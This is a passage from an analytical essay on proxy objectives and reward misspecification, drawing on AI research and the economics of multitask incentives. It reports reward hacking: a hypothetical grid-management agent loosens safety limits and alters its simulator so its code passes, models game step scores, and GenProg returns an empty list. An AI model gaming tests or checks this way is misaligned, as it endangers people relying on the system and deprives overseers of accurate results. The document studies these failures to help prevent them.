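They define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the best average result from a policy chosen with no knowledge of the world or the designer's wishes. Their example is a robot with an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there. The second is the best average result when a system that knows its environment thoroughly optimises an objective unrelated to the designer's wishes. This can be much worse, because the system is competent enough to rearrange the world. A catastrophe is a result below a threshold that lies between the two baselines,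 so it is no better than the first baseline.

Another of their examples is a coding agent that manages software for an energy grid. It is rewarded for reducing outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes put the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that took random actions would struggle to get any software change accepted.

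Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that a proxy must carry about the true objective to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ D ÷ p.

Here p is the chance that a capable system could bring about the most easily achieved outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no distributions. In one, the probability of "yes" is the catastrophe threshold. In the other, it is the result of optimising an unrelated objective plus half that result's standard deviation. D is large when good outcomes are rare. Dividing by p raises the minimum because the designer must write the objective before knowing which outcomes will be achievable, and so must identify enough good ones to have alternatives.

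In the simplest version of the model, every outcome is worth either 1 or 0. If one outcome in a thousand is good and the threshold is 0.5, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 4 million bits. A human choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so learning the objective from such choices alone would take at least 4 million choices. If p is one in a billion, it would take at least 4 billion.

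Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger amounts, estimating that a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes to specify and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on how much data it takes to describe one in full. D would reach terabytes only if good outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes that are equally good, and p becomes the chance of achieving something in a given group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely helps, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all achievable or all out of reach. That assumption is hard to accept for a broad group such as "the grid stays up and no safety limit changes". A capable system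 could nearly always achieve some version of it, and one such group would bring p close to 1 and leave a minimum of only D bits. The result therefore depends mainly on how far an AI system can generalise from a few judgements to a large class of outcomes.

They also prove that limited capability can be both safe and useful, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. The system starts from the best policies available without any information, and a setting for optimisation pressure limits how far it can move away from them. If some of those starting policies are better than others, then however few bits the designer can convey, some combination of proxy and pressure gives a better average result than the uninformed baseline. The theorem doesn't identify the right level of pressure, and the improvement it guarantees may be slight. In practice, developers limit pressure by stopping training early or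 by keeping a language model close to its pretrained version.

Both results concern an objective that the designer fixes before the system learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues expect that updating the objective along the way would help, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under strong assumptions, updates can prevent the loss in their model.

We can't determine whether omission or misweighting is worse by counting missing bits, because every bit counts the same regardless of what it is about. Suppose the true weight of well-being in the recommendation example is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and the designer doesn't know which. One proxy omits well-being, and another always gives it a weight of 1. Neither proxy depends on the true weight, so both carry zero bits of information about it. If the true weight is 2, the proxy that includes well-being loses about 6% of the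 available utility, while the one that omits it loses 35%.

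## When is a slightly wrong weight as bad as a missing value?

In the shopping model with linear utility, weight errors of 25% and 30% moved the whole budget to the wrong good. An agent that acts over many steps can be just as sensitive to weight errors. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that gets the worst possible result because its proxy gives a small reward to a step on the way to the goal.

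### A stepping stone that pays too much

The example has three states. The agent earns nothing in the common state, loses 1 point for each step it spends on the stepping stone, and earns M points at the goal. At each step it chooses to stay or move. Moving from the common state takes it to the stepping stone with probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it was. Moving from the stepping stone always leads to the goal, and from the goal the agent always returns to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step.

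Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves spends, on average, 100 steps in the common state, one on the stepping stone and one at the goal. It earns 99 points every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average. (The general formula is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε).)

Suppose the proxy gives M/20, or 5 points, for each step on the stepping stone. Always moving then earns 105 proxy points every 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 5 per step. The agent therefore goes to the stepping stone and never leaves. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can get.

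The agent gets stuck whenever the proxy pays more than εM/(1 + ε) for the stepping stone, which is 0.99 points in this case. Below that figure it behaves perfectly. Setting the stepping stone's reward to zero would fix the problem, so by the reweighting test this is a misweighting. Leaving something out of the proxy does less harm:

| Proxy | What the agent does | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
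| Correct rewards | Keeps returning to the goal | 0.97 |
| Stepping stone's cost omitted | Keeps returning to the goal | 0.97 |
| Goal omitted | Stays in the common state | 0 |
| Stepping stone pays 5 points | Stays on the stepping stone | −1 |

The 5-point error does harm, though it is small next to the goal's 100 points, because the agent can collect the 5 points on every step and the 100 only about once every 102 steps. The same error would do no harm if the goal were easier to reach. With ε at 0.1, always moving earns 8.75 per step under the proxy, which is more than 5, so the agent keeps returning to the goal. A reward of M/20 traps the agent only if ε is below 1/19.

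Marklund and colleagues also prove, more generally, that mixing any share of *future value* into the true reward, however small, produces a proxy that keeps the agent on the stepping stone if M is large enough and ε small enough. A state's future value is the reward an agent can expect to collect from that state onwards, compared with the average. The stepping stone has a low reward but a high future value, because the goal is one step away. In the numerical case, its future value is 97 points above the common state's, and the goal's is 99 points above. A proxy of 97% true reward and 3% future value is then enough to keep the agent on the stepping stone.

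They attribute this sensitivity to two properties of the environment:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high future value and the agent can visit them often, but their true reward is well below average.

They expect other environments with both properties to be sensitive too, though their theorem covers only this example. They point to the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key and can earn nothing more after finishing the level. In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, agents with a reward learned from human feedback stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

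Something similar can happen when developers reward language models for each step of their reasoning. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found that adding up the step scores taught a model to write high-scoring preliminary thinking without solving the problem. Scoring a solution by its worst step greatly reduced this, because extra good steps no longer raised the score. Averaging step scores is less reliable. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models with an average step score in their reward split simple operations into many correct sub-steps. When the formula instead divided the reward by the number of steps, they put the whole solution into a single step.

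### How human choices can produce this error

Developers can train a reward model on people's choices between short clips of behaviour. The standard method fits the model to give the preferred clip the higher total reward. It assumes people judge each clip only by what happens in it.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024) argue in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that people also care about what is likely to happen next. Someone who only wants to win at chess will prefer a clip in which the opponent loses a queen, because that makes winning more likely. The standard method can then learn a reward for capturing queens, even though the person wants that only as a means to winning.

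Marklund and colleagues calculate how large this error can be. Suppose people compare single moves from the same state and judge each by its reward plus the future value of where it leads. Even with unlimited data, the standard method then learns the future value instead of the reward. In the three-state example, an agent trained on this learned reward stays on the stepping stone whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). At ε = 0.01 that threshold is about 1.01. The goal is worth pursuing only if M is greater than 1, so the agent gets stuck for almost every goal worth pursuing. If people compare longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and future value.

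Marklund and Van Roy propose fitting two quantities to a person's choices, one for reward and one for what the person expects to happen later. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this recovers the person's goals even if they are wrong about how the world works. The main assumptions are that a reward function can express the person's preferences and that their choices between clips match how they imagine each clip continuing. Real choices may not be that consistent, and the three-state example shows that even a small amount of future value left in the reward can cause the problem.

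### Why the best policy jumps

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain these jumps with geometry. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting earlier steps more heavily. The policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. The possible sets of frequencies form a shape with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never act at random. Because expected reward is a weighted sum, some corner is always optimal, as in the shopping model with linear utility.

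The reward sets a direction, and the best policy is the corner farthest in that direction. A slight turn usually leaves the best policy unchanged, but past a certain angle it jumps to another corner.

In the three-state example, the shares of time an agent can spend in each state form a triangle. At one corner the agent is always in the common state, at another it is always on the stepping stone, and at the third it always moves. Even at the third corner, it spends under 1% of its time at the goal, so the triangle is almost flat. In the numerical case, turning the arrow by one degree is enough to move the optimum from the best corner to the worst. The proxy that gives 5 points is 3 degrees off. The proxy that omits the goal is about 60 degrees off but does less harm, so the angle alone doesn't determine the damage.

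The geometry also explains why true reward often rises before it falls. Training usually starts with a policy inside the shape. If the proxy and true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction raises both at first. When the policy reaches a face, it can only move along that face, and the direction that raises the proxy may now lower the true reward. In 30,400 tests on small simulated environments, Karwowski and colleagues found that true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases, and that this was less common when the angle was small.

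This result gives a rule for when to stop training. The designer must first choose an angle θ and be confident that the true reward lies within θ of the proxy. At each stage of training, the designer divides the proxy's gain by the distance the policy has moved within the shape, and stops when this ratio drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow, measured within the shape. Training past that point would lower at least one of the rewards that might be the true one.

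The rule prevented the fall in true reward in every test, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as one possible true reward would fall, even if most of the others would keep rising. The guarantee also depends on θ being large enough. With the proxy that gives 5 points for the stepping stone, the rule stops the agent from moving towards the worst corner if θ is 3.1 degrees, but the agent reaches it if the designer sets θ at 2 degrees.

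### When the highest scores are mostly error

A proxy can also give the true objective its full weight and still fail because a few outputs get scores that are far too high. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is true value and X is error. They study language models trained to maximize this score minus a penalty for departing from the original model, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Developers hope that a model that stays close to the original will avoid outputs whose reward-model scores are badly wrong.

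Whether this works depends on how common extreme errors are. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function. If the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the original model, then for any target score, however high, some policy reaches it on average with an arbitrarily small divergence from the original model.

The proof constructs such a policy by raising the probability of outputs that score above some high threshold t to c/t, which adds at least about c points to the average. Suppose the original model's scores exceed t with probability 1/t³. A policy can add 10 points or more by producing scores above 1,000 with probability 1%, at a divergence of about 0.15. It can add as much by producing scores above a million once in 100,000 outputs, at a divergence of only 0.0003. If the probability of exceeding t were e^(−t)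 instead, either change would have a divergence of about 10.

True value barely changes under such a policy, because a policy very close to the original can't have a much higher average V if V is light-tailed. The proxy score can therefore rise without limit without making the model more useful than it was before training. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the penalty in their theorem keeps true value near its starting level.

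They prove only that such policies exist, so training may not find them. When the true value V and the error X are light-tailed and independent of each other, and V has no upper limit, the average V grows without limit as developers weaken the penalty. This can fail without independence. In one of their counterexamples, V is normally distributed with mean 0, and X averages zero at every level of V but varies only when V is between −1 and 1. The highest scores then come almost entirely from errors on outputs with V no higher than 1, so the average V among them stays near or below 1 however high the scores go.

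The evidence so far suggests that heavy tails aren't the usual problem in current reward models. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and the scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models would score very highly. If a system produced the best text from that search 1% of the time, its average score would rise by less than 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, likewise describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. They created heavy tails in some experiments by distorting the scores, but in others heavy tails arose when text exploited weaknesses in the reward model. They prove that a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily, limits how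 far the proxy score can rise, though this doesn't guarantee any gain in true value.

A mismeasured value can behave like an omitted one at extreme scores. The proxy U = V + X includes the true value V at full weight, but if the error X is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average V among outputs scoring above a threshold falls back toward its average across all outputs as the threshold rises. The effective weight of V among those high-scoring outputs is then close to zero, as it eventually was for dead rats in Hanoi. The designer can't fix this by changing a weight, because the reward model outputs only U, not V and X separately.

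El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough guide to how selective one can be when errors have heavy tails. If the proxy and the goal have correlation ρ, selecting less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates can become counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, this limit is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

### When small errors stay small

The size of the errors in a proxy reward limits the harm they can do. Suppose the proxy differs from the true reward by at most δ in every state, and we choose the policy that scores highest on the proxy. The proxy can overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best policy by at most δ per step each, so the chosen policy earns at most 2δ less true reward per step than the best one. If the only error is that one state's reward is too high by δ, the limit is δ.

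The three-state example comes close to that limit. The agent gets stuck once the proxy's reward for the stepping stone is slightly more than 1.99 points too high, and it then loses 1.97 points per step. The error looks small only next to the goal's 100 points. Designers should compare errors with the average reward per step, because a repeated error can change that average.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives a similar limit for agents that discount future rewards by a factor γ per step. Changing every reward by at most δ changes the best achievable total by at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can change the total by up to 1. The policy can still change completely if two actions are nearly tied.

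Switching between actions with nearly equal rewards does little harm if the reward includes everything that matters, but it can do a lot of harm if the reward omits something important. Xu discusses models that developers reward only for correct final answers. Sound reasoning and a shortcut with an invented justification can earn the same reward, so a tiny change elsewhere in the reward may determine which one the model uses. A small weight error is therefore more dangerous when the reward also omits a value.

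A small error won't change the best policy if that policy's true reward exceeds every other policy's by more than 2δ per step. It also helps if the agent can't keep collecting reward for the same means to a goal. If the stepping stone gave its 5 points only once per visit, the agent would gain nothing more by staying and would go on to the goal.

Adding a reward for randomness also prevents sudden jumps. Xu proves that the policy then changes smoothly as the reward changes, although the agent acts more randomly. This helps most when two policies score almost the same under the proxy. Unless the reward for randomness were large, it would do little for the agent on the stepping stone, which earns 5 points per step under the proxy by staying and 1.03 by always moving.

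## What does the economics of incentives say about unpaid and wrongly paid tasks?

An employer who pays for performance also writes a proxy objective. The true objective is what the worker's efforts are worth to the employer, and the proxy is the pay formula, which can omit a task or pay too much or too little for it. Economists have modelled both errors since about 1990 and have tested the models on real workers. They found that when one task goes unpaid, paying exactly what the other tasks are worth is usually a mistake.

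### One worker, several tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, describe a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The employer can't see the efforts, only measures of some of them, and each measure contains random noise. Pay is a fixed salary plus a rate for each measure,

w = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …,

which is the weighted sum of a simple proxy objective with a salary added. The worker chooses the efforts that give the best combination of high pay and low personal cost. The salary β doesn't affect that choice, so only the rates direct effort.

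In this model, effort on one task makes further effort on another more tiring. The worker doesn't mind a certain amount of work and will do it without extra pay, dividing it among the tasks as the employer asks, but will do more only for extra pay.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is a school that can test basic skills but can't measure creative thinking. To put numbers on it, let t₁ be a teacher's effort on basic skills and t₂ the effort on creative thinking, and let the teacher's personal cost be

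C = ½(t₁ − 5)² + ½(t₂ − 5)² + ½(t₁ − 5)(t₂ − 5).

With no bonus, the teacher gives 5 units to each, where the cost is lowest. The last term makes the tasks compete. Now the school pays a bonus of α for each unit of basic skills. The teacher raises t₁ until one more unit costs as much as it earns, and changes t₂ until a further change would save nothing:

(t₁ − 5) + ½(t₂ − 5) = α

(t₂ − 5) + ½(t₁ − 5) = 0

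By the second equation, each extra unit of basic skills reduces creative thinking by half a unit. The solution is t₁ = 5 + 4α/3 and t₂ = 5 − 2α/3, so a bonus of α = 3 moves the teacher from 5 units of each to 9 units of basic skills and 3 of creative thinking.

### The right rate for one task depends on the others

Suppose a unit of basic skills is worth 3 to the school and a unit of creative thinking is worth 4. The table shows the total value of the teaching minus the teacher's cost. Bonus payments don't appear in it because they only move money from the school to the teacher.

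| Bonus per unit of basic skills | Basic skills | Creative thinking | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 35 |
| 1 | 6.33 | 4.33 | 35.67 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 33 |

Each extra unit of basic skills adds 3 in value but reduces creative thinking by half a unit, a loss of 2. The best bonus is therefore 1 per unit, a third of what basic skills are worth. A bonus of 3, their full value, is worse than no bonus.

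The general formula for the best rate is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the values of one unit of the first and second tasks. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast the cost of an extra unit of each task rises as the worker does more of that task, and C₁₂ measures how fast it rises as the worker does more of the other. The worker therefore does C₁₂/C₂₂ fewer units of the second task for each extra unit of the first. For this teacher, the ratio is ½. The denominator accounts for noise and equals 1 if there is none.

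If creative thinking were worth 6, the best bonus would be zero, even with a perfect test of basic skills. Above 6, the formula gives a negative rate, so the school would pay less for better scores. Teachers could exploit that by letting scores fall, and Holmstrom and Milgrom note that the best rate may be zero if teachers can do this at no cost to themselves. If the two tasks helped each other instead, so that the last term of the cost had a minus sign, the best bonus would be 5 for a task worth 3.

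A designer who can't measure some value faces the same choice. By the reweighting test, the proxy's fault is an omission, and no weights will produce the behaviour the designer wants. But some weights give better results than others, and the best ones usually differ from what the included values are worth.

### When a fixed wage is best

The teacher's two tasks competed only partly. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's main model, how tiring the work is depends only on total effort, so an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on another. The worker then puts all their effort into the better-paid task, which is a corner solution.

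Their example is a contractor who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Suppose the contractor is happy to work 40 hours a week for a flat fee, and the owner asks for 30 hours of careful work and 10 hours spent on speed. The contractor has no reason to refuse, but if the owner adds a bonus of even a penny for speed, a contractor who cares only about money and effort spends all 40 hours on speed.

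Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed fee with no bonus is the best contract of this kind under the following conditions:

- The worker will do some work without extra pay and will divide it as the employer asks.
- The tasks draw on the same effort and compete fully for it.
- The employer can't measure one of them at all.
- The job is worth nothing without the unmeasured task.

The result holds even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The last condition is needed because a fast, careless job may still be valuable enough to make a bonus for speed the better choice. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the result to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely reward timely completion while contracts for commercial building often do. Commercial work is more standardised, so buyers can check its quality.

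An employer can also protect an unmeasured task by making the worker bear the loss from neglecting it. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales and bear the loss if they run the restaurant down, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. The employer can also restrict competing activities, which Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend especially when the work done for the employer is hard to measure. They also find that an employer with two workers should give one the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and the other the rest.

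### Noisy measures

Noise is a separate reason for rates to differ from values. If tasks don't compete, the best rate for task i is

αᵢ = Bᵢ ÷ (1 + rCᵢᵢσᵢ²),

where r is the worker's dislike of risk and σᵢ² is the variance of the noise. Take two tasks worth 10 per unit each, with r and both cost terms equal to 1. If the noise variances are 1 and 4, the best rates are 5 and 2. Someone who tried to infer the employer's priorities from the pay formula would think that the first task mattered two and a half times as much.

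The employer pays a lower rate for the noisier task because a higher rate would make pay depend heavily on luck, and the worker would have to be compensated for that risk. An AI system needs no such compensation. But a noisy measure may still deserve a lower weight in an AI objective, because a search for high scores partly selects options that scored well by luck. If half the variance in a measure is noise, the best estimate of the underlying quality usually moves by only half as much as the measure does. The weights therefore shouldn't simply match the values of the attributes, even when the proxy omits nothing.

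### Measuring distortion by an angle

Often an employer has one overall score, such as an average test result, and can choose how much to pay per point but not what the score includes. Economists call the resulting difficulties "get what you pay for" problems, a phrase used in a survey of incentive models in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001). George Baker proposed a way to measure how distorted such a score is, in the same line of work as an earlier paper by Feltham and Xie. *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006) sets out the model.

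Let the vector F list how much a unit of effort on each task adds to the true objective, and let G list how much it adds to the score. The worker's cost is half the sum of the squared efforts. With no noise, the calculation goes as follows:

1. If the employer pays α per point, the worker puts αgᵢ units of effort into task i, where one more unit would cost as much as it earns.
2. This produces value of α(F·G) at a cost of ½α²|G|². F·G is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |G|² is the sum of the squares of G's entries.
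3. The surplus, value minus cost, is highest when α = F·G/|G|². It then equals (F·G)²/(2|G|²).
4. If the employer could pay for true value directly, the worker would put fᵢ units into task i, for a surplus of ½|F|².
5. Dividing the first surplus by the second gives (F·G)²/(|F|²|G|²), which is the squared cosine of the angle between F and G.

Suppose four tasks matter equally, so F = (1, 1, 1, 1).

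| Score (G) | Error | Efforts under the best pay rate | Share of ideal surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 1, 1) | Two tasks count double | 1.2, 1.2, 0.6, 0.6 | 90% |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | One task omitted | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 75% |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | Two tasks omitted | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 50% |
| (10, 1, 1, 1) | One task counts tenfold | 1.26, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13 | 41% |

Giving one of the four tasks ten times its correct weight loses more surplus than leaving out two tasks. Giving it three times its correct weight loses exactly as much as leaving out one. Underweighting a task does less damage. Halving its weight leaves 94% of the surplus, and dividing it by ten leaves 80%, only slightly more than the 75% left when the task is omitted.

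Omitting two of the recommendation system's four attributes left 71% of the best possible utility, which is the cosine of the angle. The geometry is the same here, but the share is the squared cosine, 50%, because the surplus also counts the cost of effort.

A score can also reward a worthless activity. If a fifth activity, drilling pupils on last year's questions, has no true value but raises the score twice as much per unit of effort as each real task does, the share of the ideal surplus falls to 50%. Omitting two real tasks from the score causes the same drop.

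These figures assume that the employer sets the best pay rate for the score in use, which is lower for a more distorted score. For (10, 1, 1, 1), the best rate is about 0.13 per point. At 1 per point, the worker puts 10 units into the first task, and the total cost of 51.5 far exceeds the value of 13. At twice the best rate, the surplus is zero for any score. Similarly, when a language model is trained with a penalty for departing from its original version, multiplying all its rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty by ten, so the pay rate corresponds to optimisation pressure.

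The angle is a reliable guide to the loss only because effort responds smoothly to pay and the tasks don't compete. This employer would lose about 0.3% of the surplus from an error of 3 degrees, while an error of that size gave the agent on the stepping stone the worst possible result. Omitting a task does much more harm when tasks compete. The best bonus for basic skills alone would achieve 36% of the gain available from paying for both if the teacher's two tasks didn't compete, but it achieves 8% with the competition in the example above.

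Kaarbøe and Olsen add that workers respond not only to their current pay but also to the promotion or higher salary that good results can bring later. If these career incentives already push people towards one aspect of quality, the employer may do better with a pay measure that leans towards quantity than with one that matches the true objective, because the two distortions can offset each other.

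### A factory experiment

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) tested the central prediction in five factories in Fujian, China, between 2009 and 2012. The 126 workers did simple jobs such as packing clocks, alarms and GPS attachments. The factories counted each worker's output but inspected no more than 5% of it and didn't record who made the inspected items, so quality was close to an omitted value. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every item and traced it to the worker who made it.

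After a baseline period, each worker had one round with a bonus and one without, and half had the bonus first. The bonus paid for every item above an hourly target and came to about 40% of base pay. In the round without a bonus, workers got only a letter encouraging them to work hard.

Output was about 16% higher with the bonus than with the letter alone. The average defect rate was 0.9% in the baseline period, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. Hong and colleagues estimate that the bonus raised the defect rate by 72% compared with the letter. That estimate is less reliable than it looks. It uses logarithms, which are undefined at zero, and about a quarter of the hourly defect rates were zero, so they had to add a tiny number to each rate. In the plain averages, the defect rate was a third higher with the bonus than with the letter, with a p-value of 0.06.

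Output still rose after subtracting defects, so the factories probably gained from a formula that left out quality. For a brake manufacturer, the same increase in defects could outweigh the extra output.

The effect came almost entirely from workers on a fixed hourly wage, whose output rose by 29% and defect rate by 97%. Workers who already earned a piece rate (a payment for each item) raised output by less than 4%, with no statistically significant change in defects. In the model, workers on piece rates have already moved effort from quality to quantity, so a further bonus shifts less effort. The result therefore doesn't mean that piece rates protect quality.

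It also mattered that nobody seemed to be checking quality. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, which found no such trade-off on tasks where managers could see the quality. They also cite an economics journal that paid its referees to meet a deadline. The referees became faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, got no worse, but their anonymous reports to the papers' authors became slightly shorter.

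### Bonuses for teachers

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied a two-year scheme in Kenya that offered prizes to teachers at 50 primary schools, chosen at random from 100. The prizes, such as suits and tea sets, were worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary. They went to teachers at the schools with the best or most improved average results in district exams. To stop schools from discouraging weak pupils, the formula gave a very low score to any pupil who missed an exam.

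By the second year, the prize schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the formula than the comparison schools. About two thirds of that gain came from getting more pupils to sit the exams. An absent pupil counted for about 13 points out of 100 on average, and one who sat the exams scored about 38, so getting an absent pupil to sit them added about 25 points. The results of pupils who sat the exams rose by less than 2 points.

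On separate exams that did not affect the prizes, the second-year gain was close to zero, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. Teachers were absent as often as before, about a fifth of the time, and assigned no more homework. They held more exam-preparation sessions, and their pupils improved more on multiple-choice questions than on questions that required written answers. But Glewwe and colleagues found no damage to the broader outcomes they measured.

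In an experiment in India, paying teachers for results in two subjects also raised scores in two others. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, randomly assigned 300 government primary schools in Andhra Pradesh to individual bonuses, bonuses shared by the whole school, or no bonuses, with 100 schools in each group. The bonuses depended on pupils' improvement in maths and language and averaged about 3% of annual salary. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in the schools without bonuses. They also scored 0.11 higher in science and 0.18 higher in social studies, which did not count towards the bonuses.

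Muralidharan and Sundararaman checked whether the gains came only from practice at taking tests. Pupils in the bonus schools did better on new questions as well as repeated ones, and on questions that tested a familiar skill in an unfamiliar way. Their gains in the unpaid subjects seem to have come through better maths and, especially, better language skills. Beyond the effect of those improvements, the bonus had almost no effect on social studies and a slightly negative one on science. Glewwe and colleagues were more cautious about an earlier version of the study, because general exam technique could also have helped in the unpaid subjects.

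### What separates harm from spillover?

The paid task may help or hinder the unpaid one. A child who reads better learns more from a science book, so a bonus for language supports science even if nobody is thinking about science. Working faster on an assembly line does nothing to prevent mistakes and leaves less time to catch them.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman also stress that the effect of a bonus depends on how much effort people make without one. Suppose an hour of drilling for a test teaches pupils half as much as an hour of good teaching, and a bonus leads a teacher to spend 15 hours a week on drilling and none on good teaching. Pupils then learn as much as they would from 7.5 hours of good teaching, which is an improvement if the teacher used to do 6 hours of it and a loss if the teacher used to do 10. Surveys in India had found a quarter of teachers absent on any given day and fewer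 than half doing any teaching, which left a lot of room for improvement.

A bonus can be worthwhile overall when workers have effort to spare, but the unpaid task can still suffer. The factory workers on hourly wages had the most room to do more, and the quality of their work fell the most. Teachers in India and Kenya were often absent, yet scores in unpaid subjects improved in India, while scores on the unpaid exams in Kenya hardly changed.

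The results in India and Kenya may differ because the paid activity was closer to good teaching in India. Muralidharan and Sundararaman suggest that in India, where exams are central to schooling, preparing for a test is not very different from ordinary good teaching. Under the Kenyan formula, teachers had an easier option, which was to get more pupils to take the exam. The Kenyan prizes also depended on the whole school's average, so each teacher gained little from their own extra work. In India, individual bonuses raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations after two years, and shared bonuses raised them by 0.15. Glewwe and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether the schemes, the settings or the measurements explain the different results.

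### How far the comparison with AI goes

A training reward resembles a pay formula because both direct limited capacity towards whatever earns more. The result about the best pay rates doesn't depend on human psychology, only on tasks that compete and a value that earns nothing. A coding agent with a limited computation budget meets both conditions if its reward counts passed tests but not readability. Researchers applied the theory to language models in 2026. Under the theory, designers who can't measure a value should put less weight on attributes that compete with it and more on attributes that support it.

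The fixed-wage result is harder to apply to AI because it depends on workers being willing to do some work without extra pay. A contractor on a flat fee still turns up and takes some care, but an untrained robot learns nothing from a constant reward. A pretrained language model is more like the contractor. Without any reward, it has learned habits from human writing, such as explaining its answers, and it can follow instructions about how to divide its effort. For such a model, the equivalent of a fixed wage is to leave a task out of reward training and rely on instructions.

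However, reward training changes the model itself, so a language model that loses a habit during training doesn't get it back when the rewards stop. A bonus, by contrast, can leave a teacher's own wish to teach well intact. After the Kenyan prizes ended, scores and exam attendance in the prize schools were again about the same as in other schools.

People also tire, which is why the worker whose score counted one task tenfold still did a little of the other three. Software doesn't tire, so something else, such as a limit on optimisation pressure or diminishing returns in the task itself, has to keep it from putting all its effort into one task. If both are weak, the corner solution that ruins the remodelling job is a better guide to an AI system than the 41% in the table.

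Some of the employer's remedies also apply to AI. Developers can restrict what a system may do, or give easily tested work and hard-to-test work to separate systems. They can also make it hard for a system to predict which task will earn more reward, though with human workers this makes pay riskier.

Employers can also choose whom they hire. Chaigneau (2026) shows that a firm does best with managers whose preferences lean towards the parts of the job it measures badly. The firm can then tie pay closely to the parts it measures well without those managers neglecting the rest. This could explain why companies committed to environmental and social goals hire chief executives who care about those goals, but base little of the executives' pay on meeting them. AI developers have to train the right preferences into a system instead of hiring for them, often using the same imperfect measures that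 left the value out.

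## Which error lies behind the documented cases of specification gaming?

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, keeps a public list of AI systems that satisfied their objectives in ways nobody intended. It had about 60 examples when Krakovna and colleagues wrote about it in 2020. In the best-known examples, the proxy left something out or measured it badly, and the designers could not have fixed either problem by changing weights. The clearest examples of misweighting come from other sources, including a review of rewards for self-driving cars and a set of internal Facebook documents.

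The reweighting test sorts these cases by asking whether new weights on the existing terms would make the wanted behaviour score highest.

### Loopholes that new weights wouldn't close

GenProg is a system that repairs faulty software by making random changes and keeping the versions that do best on a set of tests. Its developers once gave it a broken sorting program and a test that checked whether the output was in order. Westley Weimer, one of the developers, recounted in 2013 that GenProg made the program return an empty list, which has no items out of order. An empty list and a correctly sorted one both get full marks on this test, so no weight on the test would score the sorted list higher. The developers needed a second test to check that every item in the input was also in the output.

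A similar tie probably explains why the robot arm flipped a red block instead of stacking it on a blue one. If the blocks are equally tall, flipping the red block raises its bottom face as high as stacking would. Flipping then earns the same reward as stacking and is easier to learn. A higher weight on the height of that face would raise both scores equally. The designers needed either to add the two criteria that the reward omitted or to measure directly whether the red block was resting on the blue one.

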